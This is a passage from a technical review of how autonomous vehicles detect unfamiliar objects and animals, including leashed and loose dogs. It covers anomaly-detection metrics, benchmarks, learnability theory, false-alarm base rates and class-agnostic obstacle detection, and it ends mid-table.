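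In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each pixel of a street image was. Rejecting the most unusual pixels greatly reduced labelling errors, but left less of the image labelled. One of their example safety requirements is that the network must keep labels on at least half of the pixels. The car can't assume that the rejected areas are empty, so it still needs a way to handle them.

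Huang and colleagues tested early methods for recognizing unfamiliar objects by inserting strange objects into KITTI lidar scenes. No method was best for everything, and each tended to catch particular types of object. The tests included only objects that the detector had reported, so the results don't cover an animal that it missed altogether.

### Training on outliers

Engineers can also train the network to respond weakly to examples of unfamiliar things, called *outliers*. For ordinary pictures, training rewards the right label. For outliers, it rewards spreading the probability evenly over all the labels, using a penalty such as

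penalty = p₁ ln(Kp₁) + p₂ ln(Kp₂) + …

where K is the number of labels and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. With three labels, the penalty is zero when each gets a third. The sheep's probabilities of 11%, 82% and 7% would give a penalty of 0.51, so training on the sheep as an outlier would push them closer together.

This method needs outliers that represent what the car will meet. Driving datasets contain some unlabelled objects that engineers can use as outliers, but most belong to a few recurring types, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. A network trained on them may learn to recognise bins rather than to respond to anything strange.

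In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made artificial outliers from the road surface in lidar scans. Their program picks a patch of road, generates a smooth random pattern over it, and raises the points where the pattern is highest. It labels the largest resulting lump as unfamiliar. They also trained a module to correct the anomaly score, because some kinds of object, such as road and buildings, supply far more lidar points than others.

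The choice of outliers made a large difference. On the validation scenes of a lidar benchmark, the method had an average precision (AP) of 2.1 when it trained only on unlabelled objects and 67.1 when it trained only on raised road. It did best, at 74.2, when it used both and treated the unlabelled objects as uncertain examples. Raised road may be quite a good stand-in for a dog lying in the lane, though it isn't much like a deer.

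### Measuring an alarm

Researchers can compare alarms without fixing a threshold by using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%.

For example, suppose two unfamiliar objects score 0.9 and 0.4, and five familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. There are ten ways to pair an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. The unfamiliar object scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, which is nine out of ten, so the AUROC is 90%.

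The *false-alarm rate at 95% recall* is closer to what a driver would notice. Engineers lower the threshold until the alarm catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs that also set it off. Neither this rate nor AUROC depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but AP does, so a method can have an excellent AUROC and a poor AP on the same test.

### Strange objects in street photographs

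*Anomaly segmentation* gives every pixel an anomaly score, producing a map of the strange parts of a picture. Early methods calculated softmax, entropy or energy scores pixel by pixel. Newer ones first divide the picture into regions, and some treat a region as strange if it doesn't match any known category.

The main benchmarks differ in where their anomalies come from and how many are animals. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) compares their sizes and sources.

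| Benchmark | Test and validation images | Source of the anomalies | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 and 30 | Pasted into Cityscapes images | Birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep, among other things |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 and 100 | Placed on the road | Mainly inanimate objects |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | 100 and 10 | Photographs from the web | Various animals, alongside unusual vehicles |
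| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | 382 and 30 | Placed on the road | Mainly inanimate objects |
| CODA, first version | 1,500 in all | Existing driving datasets | Dogs, among many other kinds |

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents VL-Anomaly, a method that adds knowledge from a vision-language model. On Fishyscapes Static, it has an AUROC of 98.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% at 95% recall. Those are excellent scores, but they come from the 30 validation images, and the method may be detecting a pasted cow by its edges or lighting.

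On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, VL-Anomaly has an AUROC of 96.0%. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as AP, is 69.5, compared with 46.0 for Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on. On RoadAnomaly21, which has more animals, the improvement was only 6.4 points. These scores all combine animals with other anomalies, so a method could improve by detecting more boxes without detecting any more animals.

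CODA draws on real driving, but many of its objects are not new to a trained network. Nekrasov and colleagues note that traffic cones and barriers, for example, may also appear in the training data. A high score on CODA could therefore reflect good recognition of rare objects rather than an ability to detect unfamiliar ones.

### Chairs and buckets in lidar

Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to test anomaly segmentation with lidar. They recorded 70 drives past strange objects. Two drives were in ordinary traffic, and the other 68 were on quiet roads where a helper put objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards in the way. They checked that none of these objects appeared in the training data. The examples they describe are all inanimate, so the benchmark tests unfamiliar shapes in general.

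A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to the strange object. The best of the five methods tested trained three networks separately and looked for disagreement between them. Its AUROC was 86.7%, but its average precision (AP) was just 5.2, and when set to catch 95% of the strange objects' points, it also flagged 58% of the ordinary ones. Large strange objects were often mistaken for pedestrians or vehicles. In one scene, a network classified a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty.

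Li and colleagues have the best scores so far among the published results compared here.

| Measure on the STU test scenes | Three networks, 2025 | Max logit, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 86.7% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 58.1% | 81.5% | 3.3% |
| AP | 5.2 | 0.95 | 61.3 |
| Share of objects found | 16.8% | 26.1% | 25.6% |

They describe their AP as more than ten times the previous best. Their comparison leaves out an energy-based method that several of the same researchers published in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), so the latest improvement may be smaller than that. Still, progress since the first STU results has clearly been fast.

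The results in the last row are less impressive, because the new method found only about a quarter of the objects, no more than max logit did. But it raised far fewer false alarms. Based on the published figures, it predicted about 1.5 false objects for each correct one, compared with about 89 for max logit. The test is strict. An object counts as found only if the predicted points overlap the real ones by at least half, so a badly outlined chair counts as both a miss and a false object. The share of objects missed completely is probably well below three-quarters, and a car could still avoid a chair with a rough outline.

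A false-alarm rate of 3.3% also means about 3,300 false alarms in a scan of 100,000 points, while the real object accounts for only a few dozen points. Grouping points into objects removes many of these false alarms, but it can also remove a small animal.

### Why a new animal can look familiar

An anomaly score could be high because the network has detected something new, or because it has failed to detect the things it knows. Dietterich and Guyer argue that the methods based on raw scores work mainly in the second way, a claim they call the *familiarity hypothesis*.

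The network's raw score for a category is a weighted sum of features. If legs, a head and clothing all count towards "pedestrian", an object with none of them gets a low score for that category. An object that lacks the familiar features of every category gets low scores for all of them, and the system flags it as unfamiliar. But the network never learned a feature for wool or antlers, so their presence alone can't trigger the flag.

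Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. On average, an image from a category the network had trained on strongly activated about ten features, while an image from a new category activated about six.

They then tested which features caused the drop. They trained another network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and birds, and blurred the object in copies of the pictures. Any feature whose response changed must have been responding at least partly to the object, not just to the background. Across 857 pictures of new kinds of object, such as cats and cars, nearly all the variation in the anomaly score came from how strongly the features that respond to familiar objects were active. In the picture with the highest anomaly score, weaker responses from these features lowered the raw score by 6.2, and everything else lowered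 it by 1.3.

Some new objects activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object did, and these got the lowest anomaly scores. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. For example, one model in the Fail2Drive tests was more likely to report an animal as a pedestrian if the animal's legs looked human.

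The dangerous case for a car is an animal that shares features with an inanimate object, such as a curled-up dog that resembles a bag. The system does not flag the dog as unfamiliar because all the features of a bag are present.

If the hypothesis is right, known objects in poor conditions should also cause false alarms. Blurring weakens the familiar features just as a new object does, so fog or darkness could make an ordinary pedestrian look unfamiliar. Slowing down would be sensible in both cases, but the alarm wouldn't show whether the object was new or just hard to see.

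The evidence comes from small image collections and applies most directly to networks trained without outliers. Training a network on raised lumps of road may teach it features that respond to strange shapes, but those features would cover only the kinds of strangeness that the engineers thought to generate.

### What the theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any training method can solve the problem from examples of known kinds alone. They call out-of-distribution detection *learnable* if some method gets as close as one likes to the lowest error its classifiers can achieve, as the training data grow. It must do so for every situation in a given set. In symbols,

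E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] → 0

where S is the training data, A(S) is the classifier that the method produces from them, R is the error on a mixture of known and unknown objects, and the minimum covers every classifier h that the method could have chosen.

They first show that learning requires a *linear condition*. If a fraction α of the objects are unfamiliar, then

min R = (1 − α) × min R(known) + α × min R(unknown)

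This means one classifier must do as well on both groups as the best separate classifier does on each. Suppose that deer statues are a known kind and real deer are not, and that some statues produce the same sensor readings as some real deer. A classifier that accepts everything as known makes no errors on statues, and one that flags everything as unfamiliar makes no errors on real deer, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single classifier can get both right when the readings are the same, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails.

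No method whose classifiers can give both answers can learn the task for every possible situation, because some situations include overlaps like the one between the statue and the deer.

Removing the overlaps is not always enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for situations in which known and unknown objects never produce the same reading. It holds under these conditions:

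- The classifiers have limited flexibility, which the theorem expresses as a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how many ways they can sort a set of inputs.
- For every possible input, at least one of the classifiers would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as known.

Roughly, the training examples don't settle where the known kinds end, because an unfamiliar object could lie anywhere that the examples don't reach.

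The theory has positive results too. Without overlaps, a fully connected neural network (one in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has 256 to the power of about 6.2 million possible versions. The result guarantees success only as the data grow without limit, so engineers can't use it to predict how well a detector will work after a billion images. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends the work, shows that in one case without overlaps, learning is possible only if the method can choose from practically every conceivable way of sorting the inputs.

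*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds the earlier results too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes *uniform* learning, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learning, where the amount may depend on the case. Several tasks that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the weaker, non-uniform one. That helps explain why real detectors often work, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how much data is enough.

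The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a car trained only on known kinds of object will recognise every unfamiliar one, but not an alarm that catches nearly all cows, chairs or fallen branches. Fang and colleagues conclude that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from the known ones in content and style. Developers can also change the problem by adding photographs of real animals to the training data, or a sensor that separates readings that used to overlap.

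### One correct alarm in 527

If unfamiliar objects are rare enough, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a detector goes off for 95% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones, and one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Out of ten million objects, 1,000 are unfamiliar and 9,999,000 are familiar, so the detector raises 950 correct alarms and 499,950 false ones.

The alarm goes off for 950 of the unfamiliar objects and 499,950 of the familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is correct. If the car passes 2,000 objects an hour, it will get about 100 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm roughly every five hours. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

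One reply is that the car needn't raise an alarm for everything it passes. *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that considers only objects on the road. It finds the road in the camera image, groups the lidar points on it into objects, and discards any object that a lidar detector recognises. It then uses CLIP to compare each remaining object with 16 familiar labels, such as "car", "person" and "bush", and raises an alarm only if none of them match. The list doesn't include "dog", so a dog should set off the alarm.

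Newer methods also use the layout of the scene. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines information about the road with CLIP, and *LARAD* (2026) adds spatial reasoning.

Restricting the alarm to the road can help a lot. Suppose that excluding bushes and shopfronts raises the share of unfamiliar objects to one in 100 of those checked. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, about one alarm in six would be correct. The car can also wait for an alarm in three consecutive frames. If each frame gave an independent result, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.01% and almost 99% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, though recall would drop to 86%.

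But false alarms, like misses, tend to persist from one frame to the next. If half of the false alarms and all of the correct ones persist, only about 28% of confirmed alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable if the car responds by easing off the accelerator, but it would be far too low for hard braking. The car could also ignore unfamiliar objects that pose little danger.

Restricting alarms to objects on the road works better for boxes than for animals. A box beside the road doesn't need an alarm because it will probably stay there, but a dog at the kerb may step into the road. If engineers extend the alarms to cover the pavement, they bring back many of the alarms for bins and bushes that the restriction removed.

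Bogdoll and colleagues require at least 30 lidar points for each object, so small animals may also be excluded before the later checks. A dog half a metre tall and 80 centimetres long returns about 24 points at 40 metres if the points land 14 centimetres apart in both directions. Bogdoll and colleagues had no labelled anomalies to test against, so they show selected scenes and give no recall or false-alarm rate.

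### Predicting a missed person

An alarm for unfamiliar objects may also not go off when the detector fails on a familiar one, such as a partly hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a network to predict the detector's failures directly.

They ran YOLOv8, a common detector, on photographs from COCO and labelled each photograph "unsafe" if the detector had missed at least one person. Their network then compares the features inside YOLOv8 with those from DINO, a general image network trained without human labels. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity,

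similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Training increases the similarity for safe photographs and decreases it for unsafe ones. The software raises an alarm when the similarity falls below a threshold.

With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the system accepted, compared with 64.3% in the full set, but still missed about one person in six in the accepted photographs. The system raises the percentage by setting aside photographs in which the detector is likely to miss someone, without finding any more people. A car can't set aside the street in front of it, so the alarm helps only if the car can respond by slowing down or using another sensor.

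Three standard out-of-distribution methods did little better than chance at predicting the same failures, with AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for the new system. The comparison is uneven because the new system, unlike the other three, learned from examples of failure. A simpler network that also learned from such examples, using only DINO's features, raised the share of people found to 69.1%. Still, unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a detector has missed someone in an ordinary photograph, since the three standard methods scored near chance.

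The system did worse in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six sets of unusual images, which included cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather, the share rose from 29.1% to only 34.2%. The results support Zimmermann and colleagues' figure of 85% only for ordinary images, although they conclude that the system reaches it on novel ones too. Performance on cartoons matters little for driving, but the small gain in bad weather is a concern.

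The system could reduce false alarms by ignoring strange objects that don't affect the detection of people. Engineers could train a version for dogs or deer in the same way, but they would need many labelled pictures of animals that the detector had missed, which are the hardest to find in driving logs.

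## Leashed and unleashed animals

A self-driving car has to predict where each dog it detects can go. A leash greatly affects this but barely changes how the dog looks, and the car also needs to know whether someone is holding the other end. In *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an expert gives leashed dogs, unleashed dogs and trained service dogs as examples of differences within a species that make detection and decision-making harder.

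### How far a dog can get in 1.5 seconds

A dog on the pavement stays within about two metres of its owner if it is on a two-metre leash. A loose dog running at 8 metres per second can cover 12 metres in 1.5 seconds, half the time the car had before reaching the shape at the kerb.

A resting dog takes time to reach that speed. For *Functional measurement of canine muscular fitness* (2023), Farr, Gabrysiak and colleagues filmed two Labradors sprinting from a lying position towards a reward. The dogs averaged about 5 metres per second for the first five metres and just over 8 for the next five. At that rate, they would be about 9 metres away after 1.5 seconds and 23 metres away after three. They were working dogs, and many pets would be slower. *Analysis of Racing Greyhound Path Following Dynamics Using a Tracking System* gives a top speed of just under 19.5 metres per second for racing greyhounds,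 though they need at least 80 metres to reach it.

The owner can move too. If the leash has length L and the owner walks at speed v, after t seconds the dog can be up to L + vt from where the owner started. The table compares the area each dog could reach, treated as a circle.

| Dog | Radius after 1.5 seconds | Area |
|---|---|---|
| On a 2-metre leash, owner standing | 2 m | 13 m² |
| On a 2-metre leash, owner walking at 1.4 m/s | 4.1 m | 53 m² |
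| Loose, starting from lying down | 9 m | 254 m² |
| Loose, already running at 8 m/s | 12 m | 452 m² |

The last figure is too high, because a running dog can't reverse direction instantly. Still, a car that detects that the dog is on a leash has a far smaller area to allow for.

A dog on a two-metre leash can still get 1.5 metres into the road if its owner stands half a metre from the kerb. A dog trailing a leash that nobody holds is loose. Even a person holding the leash may not be in control. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) mentions a dog-powered skateboard as an example of the unexpected situations its cars have to handle. The dog stays close to the rider, but both can move at the dog's speed.

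### A leash across the lane

Suppose the owner is on the left pavement and the dog has wandered to the right-hand kerb on an extendable leash. Neither is in the road, but the leash crosses the lane at about knee height. Many extendable leashes reach five metres or more, and a lane is about 3.5 metres wide.

A car that tracks the owner and the dog separately may correctly predict that both will stay where they are. It will then treat the lane as clear and drive into the leash. To avoid this, the car must either detect the leash or infer that the dog and the owner may be connected.

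*Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* (2020) describes a similar difficulty with an electric bicycle and a long stick. The delivery vehicle's software had too little data to determine how the two were related, so the vehicle could get stuck. With a leash, the greater danger is that the car doesn't stop. Apparently no one has published a test of how self-driving cars respond to a leash stretched across their path.

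### Can sensors detect a leash?

A leash 2 centimetres wide spans about 0.04 degrees at 30 metres. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view has 64 pixels per degree, so the leash is about 2.4 pixels wide. A 5-millimetre cord would cover only 0.6 of a pixel. A network might detect a bright leash against dark tarmac at that size, but it could easily miss a dark one at dusk.

Lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a level leash could lie entirely between two rows of beams and return nothing. If its height is random, a row has about a 2 in 5 chance of hitting it.

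A sloping leash crosses several rows, so the lidar is more likely to hit some of it. With beams 0.1 degrees apart in both directions, a two-metre leash seen from the side would get about 15 points on average. At 40 metres, with the 0.2-degree spacing assumed earlier for the dog, it would get about two. The real numbers are probably lower, because a laser beam spreads out as it travels and the leash may reflect only part of it. (These are calculations for assumed sensors. Tests with real leashes could give different results.)

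Research on wires and cables also suggests that leashes will be hard to detect. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, note that thin objects cause problems for lidar, sonar and even stereo cameras. Their method finds edges in video and reconstructs them in three dimensions over successive frames. They report good results, but a leash that swings as the dog walks would probably be harder to reconstruct than a fixed cable.

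Stereo cameras have particular trouble measuring the distance to a level leash. They measure distance by finding the same point in two images and comparing its position. If the cameras are side by side and the leash is horizontal, every point along it looks much like its neighbours, so the software can't determine which points match. In *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects* (2019), an ordinary pair of cameras detected only short stretches of wire near the objects the wires were attached to, and adding a third camera helped.

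Surveyors have a similar problem with power lines. *Learning-Based 3D Reconstruction of Power Networks from Aerial Point Clouds* (2026) lists sparse and intermittent lidar returns from wires among the remaining limits of existing methods. Many of those methods fill the gaps by linking nearby poles and fitting a curve between them, but they can link the wrong poles where poles are close together. A car could likewise look for a leash between a hand and a collar, but it might link the wrong pair on a crowded pavement.

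### Learning who is walking the dog

The driving datasets described earlier label dogs at best, and none labels leashes. Outside driving research, *Semantic Image Retrieval via Active Grounding of Visual Situations* (Quinn, Conser and colleagues, 2017) used 500 photographs of people walking dogs, with boxes drawn around the walker, the dog and the leash. It reports that leashes are often hard to tell from other lines in a picture by appearance alone.

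Their program, Situate, also learns where the dog, walker and leash usually are in relation to one another. When it finds a likely dog, it searches for a walker and a leash where the training photographs suggest they should be. It can also revise its choices. In one example, it first chose the wrong person as the walker, then switched to someone whose position fitted the dog's better, and finally found the faint leash between them.

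Quinn and colleagues tested whether the program would rank a dog-walking photograph above 400 pictures of other scenes.

| Method | Ranked first | Ranked in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Situate | 37% | 65% |
| Situate without the learned positions | 29% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN, a standard detector | 24% | 38% |

Knowing the usual arrangement clearly helped. But the test doesn't show that Situate can distinguish a leashed dog from a loose one beside its owner, because it didn't compare matched pictures of the two. The researchers took the dog-walking photographs themselves and got the others from a different collection, so differences in style may have helped too. The test was also limited to the simplest cases. According to *Active Object Localization in Visual Situations* (2016), the full collection had 700 photographs, and these 500 each showed exactly one walker, one dog and one leash.

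Current vision-language models would probably do much better on clear photographs, but no one appears to have published how often any system correctly tells leashed dogs from loose ones in footage from a car.

Companies could create the training data from their own recordings. A leash that is almost invisible at 40 metres may be obvious at ten, so a labeller could spot it in the later frames and label the earlier ones to match. The network could then learn to estimate from a distance whether a dog is leashed. It would still need examples of loose dogs walking beside their owners, or it might learn to treat any dog near a person as leashed.

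### Why walking together is weak evidence

If the leash is too thin to detect, checking whether a dog stays close to a person and matches their pace may not reveal whether it is leashed, because loose dogs often do this too. Duranton, Bedossa and Gaunet (2017), in *Interspecific behavioural synchronization*, watched 48 unleashed dogs with their owners in an unfamiliar room. The dogs spent about 79% of the time close to their owners. They also tended to start and stop moving when their owners did, with an average delay of 3.4 seconds. *Familiar Dog or Familiar Person* also found that dogs spontaneously synchronise with people they know.

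Suppose that 90 of every 100 dogs on a street are on leashes and that all 90 are close to their owners. If the room is a fair guide, about eight of the ten loose dogs will be close to their owners as well. Among the 98 dogs near an owner, eight are therefore loose. Seeing that a dog is near its owner lowers the chance that it is loose only from 10% to about 8%. (The share of dogs on leashes is invented, and loose dogs may wander more on a street than in a room.)

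A dog far from anyone is much more likely to be loose, and an irregular path is also a clue. *Global Positioning System Derived Performance Measures Are Responsive Indicators of Physical Activity* reports that ten healthy dogs covered 32% more distance on walks off the lead than on it, and shows one dog taking a much more winding route when off the lead. But that difference builds up over a whole walk, and a car has only a few seconds to observe the dog.

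Software can use a dog's distance from people quite well when it has more time. *Deep Learning for Detecting Abandoned Dogs* (Akinwehinmi, Tena and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that classifies a dog as abandoned if nobody stays near it for 60 seconds. That could work for a fixed camera in a park, but it is far too slow for a car. The method also doesn't show whether a dog is leashed, because a dog with company can still be off its leash.

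A network that predicts movement could learn a similar shortcut. If most dogs in its training recordings were on leashes, it may predict that a loose dog beside its owner will stay there.

### Dogs in videos and online discussions

Tran and colleagues reviewed 45 papers, 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions about animals and autonomous machines, and interviewed eight experts. Fifteen of the videos involved road vehicles, mainly Teslas and Waymos, and successful detections outnumbered failures. Waymo's cars appeared to detect dogs reliably, whether the dogs were with their owners or alone.

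One Tesla driver reported taking over because the car had not detected two dogs at the roadside, and another claimed that a Tesla hit a dog without reacting. The car's display does not reliably show what the software has detected, since one Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on the screen. Waymo's display showed dogs as moving white dots.

A self-driving car may detect a dog and still hit it. A Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023 even though its software had detected the animal. According to Fortune (2023), the dog was off its leash and ran towards the side of the car. Another Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in the city in November 2025.

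We can't estimate a failure rate from these examples, because people tend to upload unusual encounters. Tran and colleagues also don't compare detection of leashed and loose dogs. They excluded purely technical papers, such as those on detection algorithms, and only nine of the 45 papers they included were direct studies of encounters between animals and machines.

A blind person relies on their guide dog, so anything that confuses the dog can affect them both. Some of the papers describe delivery robots disorienting guide dogs, or a robot and a dog blocking the pavement because neither would give way. Handlers also worry that dogs find it hard to judge the speed and direction of quiet electric cars. None of the videos showed such encounters, so they provide no evidence of how well self-driving cars handle guide dogs.

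### Treating every animal as loose

When a car can't tell whether an animal is on a leash, the cautious default is to assume it is loose. The car then plans for the larger area a loose animal could reach and doesn't need to detect the leash.

This default doesn't help when a leash is stretched across the lane. The car needs a second rule for that, such as not driving between a dog and the nearest person if an extendable leash could reach from one to the other. With this rule, the car would sometimes wait for a dog and a person who aren't together.

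How much the default delays the car depends on how the car responds. If it slows from 30 to 20 mph for 50 metres, it loses about two seconds, plus a little for changing speed. At ten dogs an hour, that is about 20 seconds, most of it needless if nine dogs in ten are on leashes. Slowing down also cuts the car's braking distance by more than half. That seems worthwhile on a residential street, though less so beside a busy dog park.

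Stopping for every dog would delay a car much more. A radius of 12 metres covers the full width of most residential streets, so a car that stopped whenever a loose dog could reach its path would stop for nearly every dog on the pavement. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) describes the same difficulty with pedestrians as the "freezing robot problem", in which a vehicle that always stops for people makes no progress. An expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues pointed out that sparing animals can cost a delivery company money by slowing its deliveries.

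A car could reduce the needless slowing by speeding up again once its camera shows a leash in someone's hand. At 15 metres, the 2-centimetre leash is nearly five pixels wide. But the software should require strong evidence first, because Quinn and colleagues found that both their program and the standard detector very often reported leashes that weren't there. Missing a real leash delays the car by a couple of seconds, but mistaking a shadow for one could make it speed up beside a loose dog.

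## Avoiding an object without classifying it

A car that treats every dog as loose still has to recognise the dog. It wouldn't need to if it avoided everything solid, alive or not. It would then avoid a llama even if its training data contained no llamas, because the llama still takes up space on the road. It would also avoid debris, which, as Nekrasov and colleagues note, contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

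### Finding things that stick up from the road

*Class-agnostic obstacle detection* finds things that occupy space on the road without saying what they are. With lidar, the simplest version is geometry. Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road and sends out a beam that should reach the road 40 metres ahead. If the beam returns from 35 metres, it has hit something above the road, at a height of

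1.8 × (1 − 35/40) = 0.225 metres

The software deletes the points that lie on the road and groups the rest into objects by how close together they are, which it can do without examples of dogs or boxes.

However, a road that climbs 22 centimetres over those 35 metres, a slope of only 0.6%, would give the same reading. The software therefore has to estimate the shape of the road. Nekrasov and colleagues tried a ground-removal program called Patchwork++ on their lidar recordings. It worked well at short range, but further away, and on roads of varying shape, it often reported obstacles that weren't there or deleted real objects along with the road.

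An *occupancy grid* divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each cell is full. A laser beam that passes through a cell is evidence that the cell is empty, and a beam that stops in the cell, called a hit, is evidence that it is full. If a hit is four times as likely from a full cell as from an empty one, two independent hits raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The car then plans a path through the empty cells.

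*Occupancy networks* are trained to fill in a similar grid, often from camera images alone. They extract features from the images, place them in a three-dimensional volume, estimate which cells are full, and usually label each full cell with a category. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a benchmark with 17 categories and a grid that reaches 40 metres from the car in each direction, with cells 40 centimetres wide. A dog half a metre tall and 80 centimetres long would fill only a few of those cells, and the shape at the kerb in the opening example would be at the edge of the grid.

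Motion can also separate an object from its surroundings. *SeMoLi* (2024) trains a network to group lidar points that are close together and move together. *LISO* (2024) finds moving objects in unlabelled recordings, then trains a detector on them. The detector learns to find objects that could move, even when they are stationary, which is close to learning animacy from motion. But it would probably recognise a standing dog only if the recordings contained enough walking dogs.

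Lidar alone doesn't always show whether a point is moving. *Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026) therefore tracks the same points in camera images, subtracts the car's own motion, and keeps only movement that persists over several frames.

### Which parts can fail on a new animal

| Part | Learned from examples? | How it could miss an unfamiliar animal |
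|---|---|---|
| Lidar distance measurement | No | Too few laser points hit the animal |
| Ground removal with Patchwork++ | No, engineers tune it | It deletes a low animal with the road |
| Occupancy grid | No | Too few hits for a cell to count as full |
| Occupancy network | Yes | It marks the animal's cells as empty |
| Grouping by motion, as in SeMoLi | Yes | It splits the animal up or merges it with its owner |

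An occupancy network learns from examples which parts of space are occupied and which are empty. It should handle a llama better than a closed-set classifier does, because a llama has a solid surface like the objects in the training data, but it could still label the llama's space as empty. In the Fail2Drive tests, one car's lidar recorded an obstacle that its network failed to detect, and the car drove into it.

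*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests an occupancy network on unfamiliar objects. The researchers used an image generator to add 26 kinds of strange object to street scenes, and three people checked more than 30,000 images for realism. The network's anomaly score had an AUROC (50% is chance) of 65.5% on one set of these scenes, 47.9% on the other, and 65.4% on real scenes from the STU lidar benchmark.

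The group found that such networks often assign unfamiliar objects to rare known kinds with high confidence. For example, its 2025 method labelled some clothing as a bicyclist. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) stores the typical features of each kind and checks how well each cell matches them. On one of the synthetic sets, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 19.3 points when some position error was allowed.

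In *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025) describe a lidar network that estimates how much evidence there is for its labels and treats a region as unknown if the evidence is weak. They report better results than earlier methods of this type.

These tests all measure whether a network can flag an object as unknown, which is harder than what a car that avoids every object needs. If the network labels clothing as a bicyclist, or a chair as a vehicle, it still marks the cells as full and the car will still avoid them. The important error for such a car is marking an object's cells as empty, and an anomaly score doesn't measure how often that happens.

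Detection gets much worse with distance, which is a problem for either purpose. The most precise method Nekrasov and colleagues tested had an average precision of 8.5 for strange objects 10 to 20 metres away, 0.4 at 30 to 40 metres, and 0.03 at 40 to 50. A car doing 30 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared.

### Sorting objects by harm

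*Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the usual labels with two, "harmful" and "harmless". The detector has to find every object and determine whether it endangers the car, without identifying what it is.

They define harm by position. A *danger zone* about as wide as a lane extends in front of the car and turns with the steering angle. Its length in metres is

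depth = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance

with speed in metres per second. At 30 mph, the zone is 27 metres long plus the minimum distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base overlaps the zone.

Taha and colleagues used this rule to label the training data but didn't give the network the zone. The network receives a camera image, a lidar scan, the car's speed and the steering angle, and has to learn the rule from the labels. It is a modified version of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data in a view from above.

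All the data came from the CARLA simulator. The training set had 33,802 samples containing vehicles, pedestrians and static objects, and about one labelled object in 18 was harmful. The test set had 6,351 samples and added 11 kinds of object that the network had not been trained on, including barrels, mailboxes, hay bales, shopping bags and cardboard boxes. None of the 11 kinds was an animal. The table gives mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

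| What the score covers | Harmful | Harmless | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
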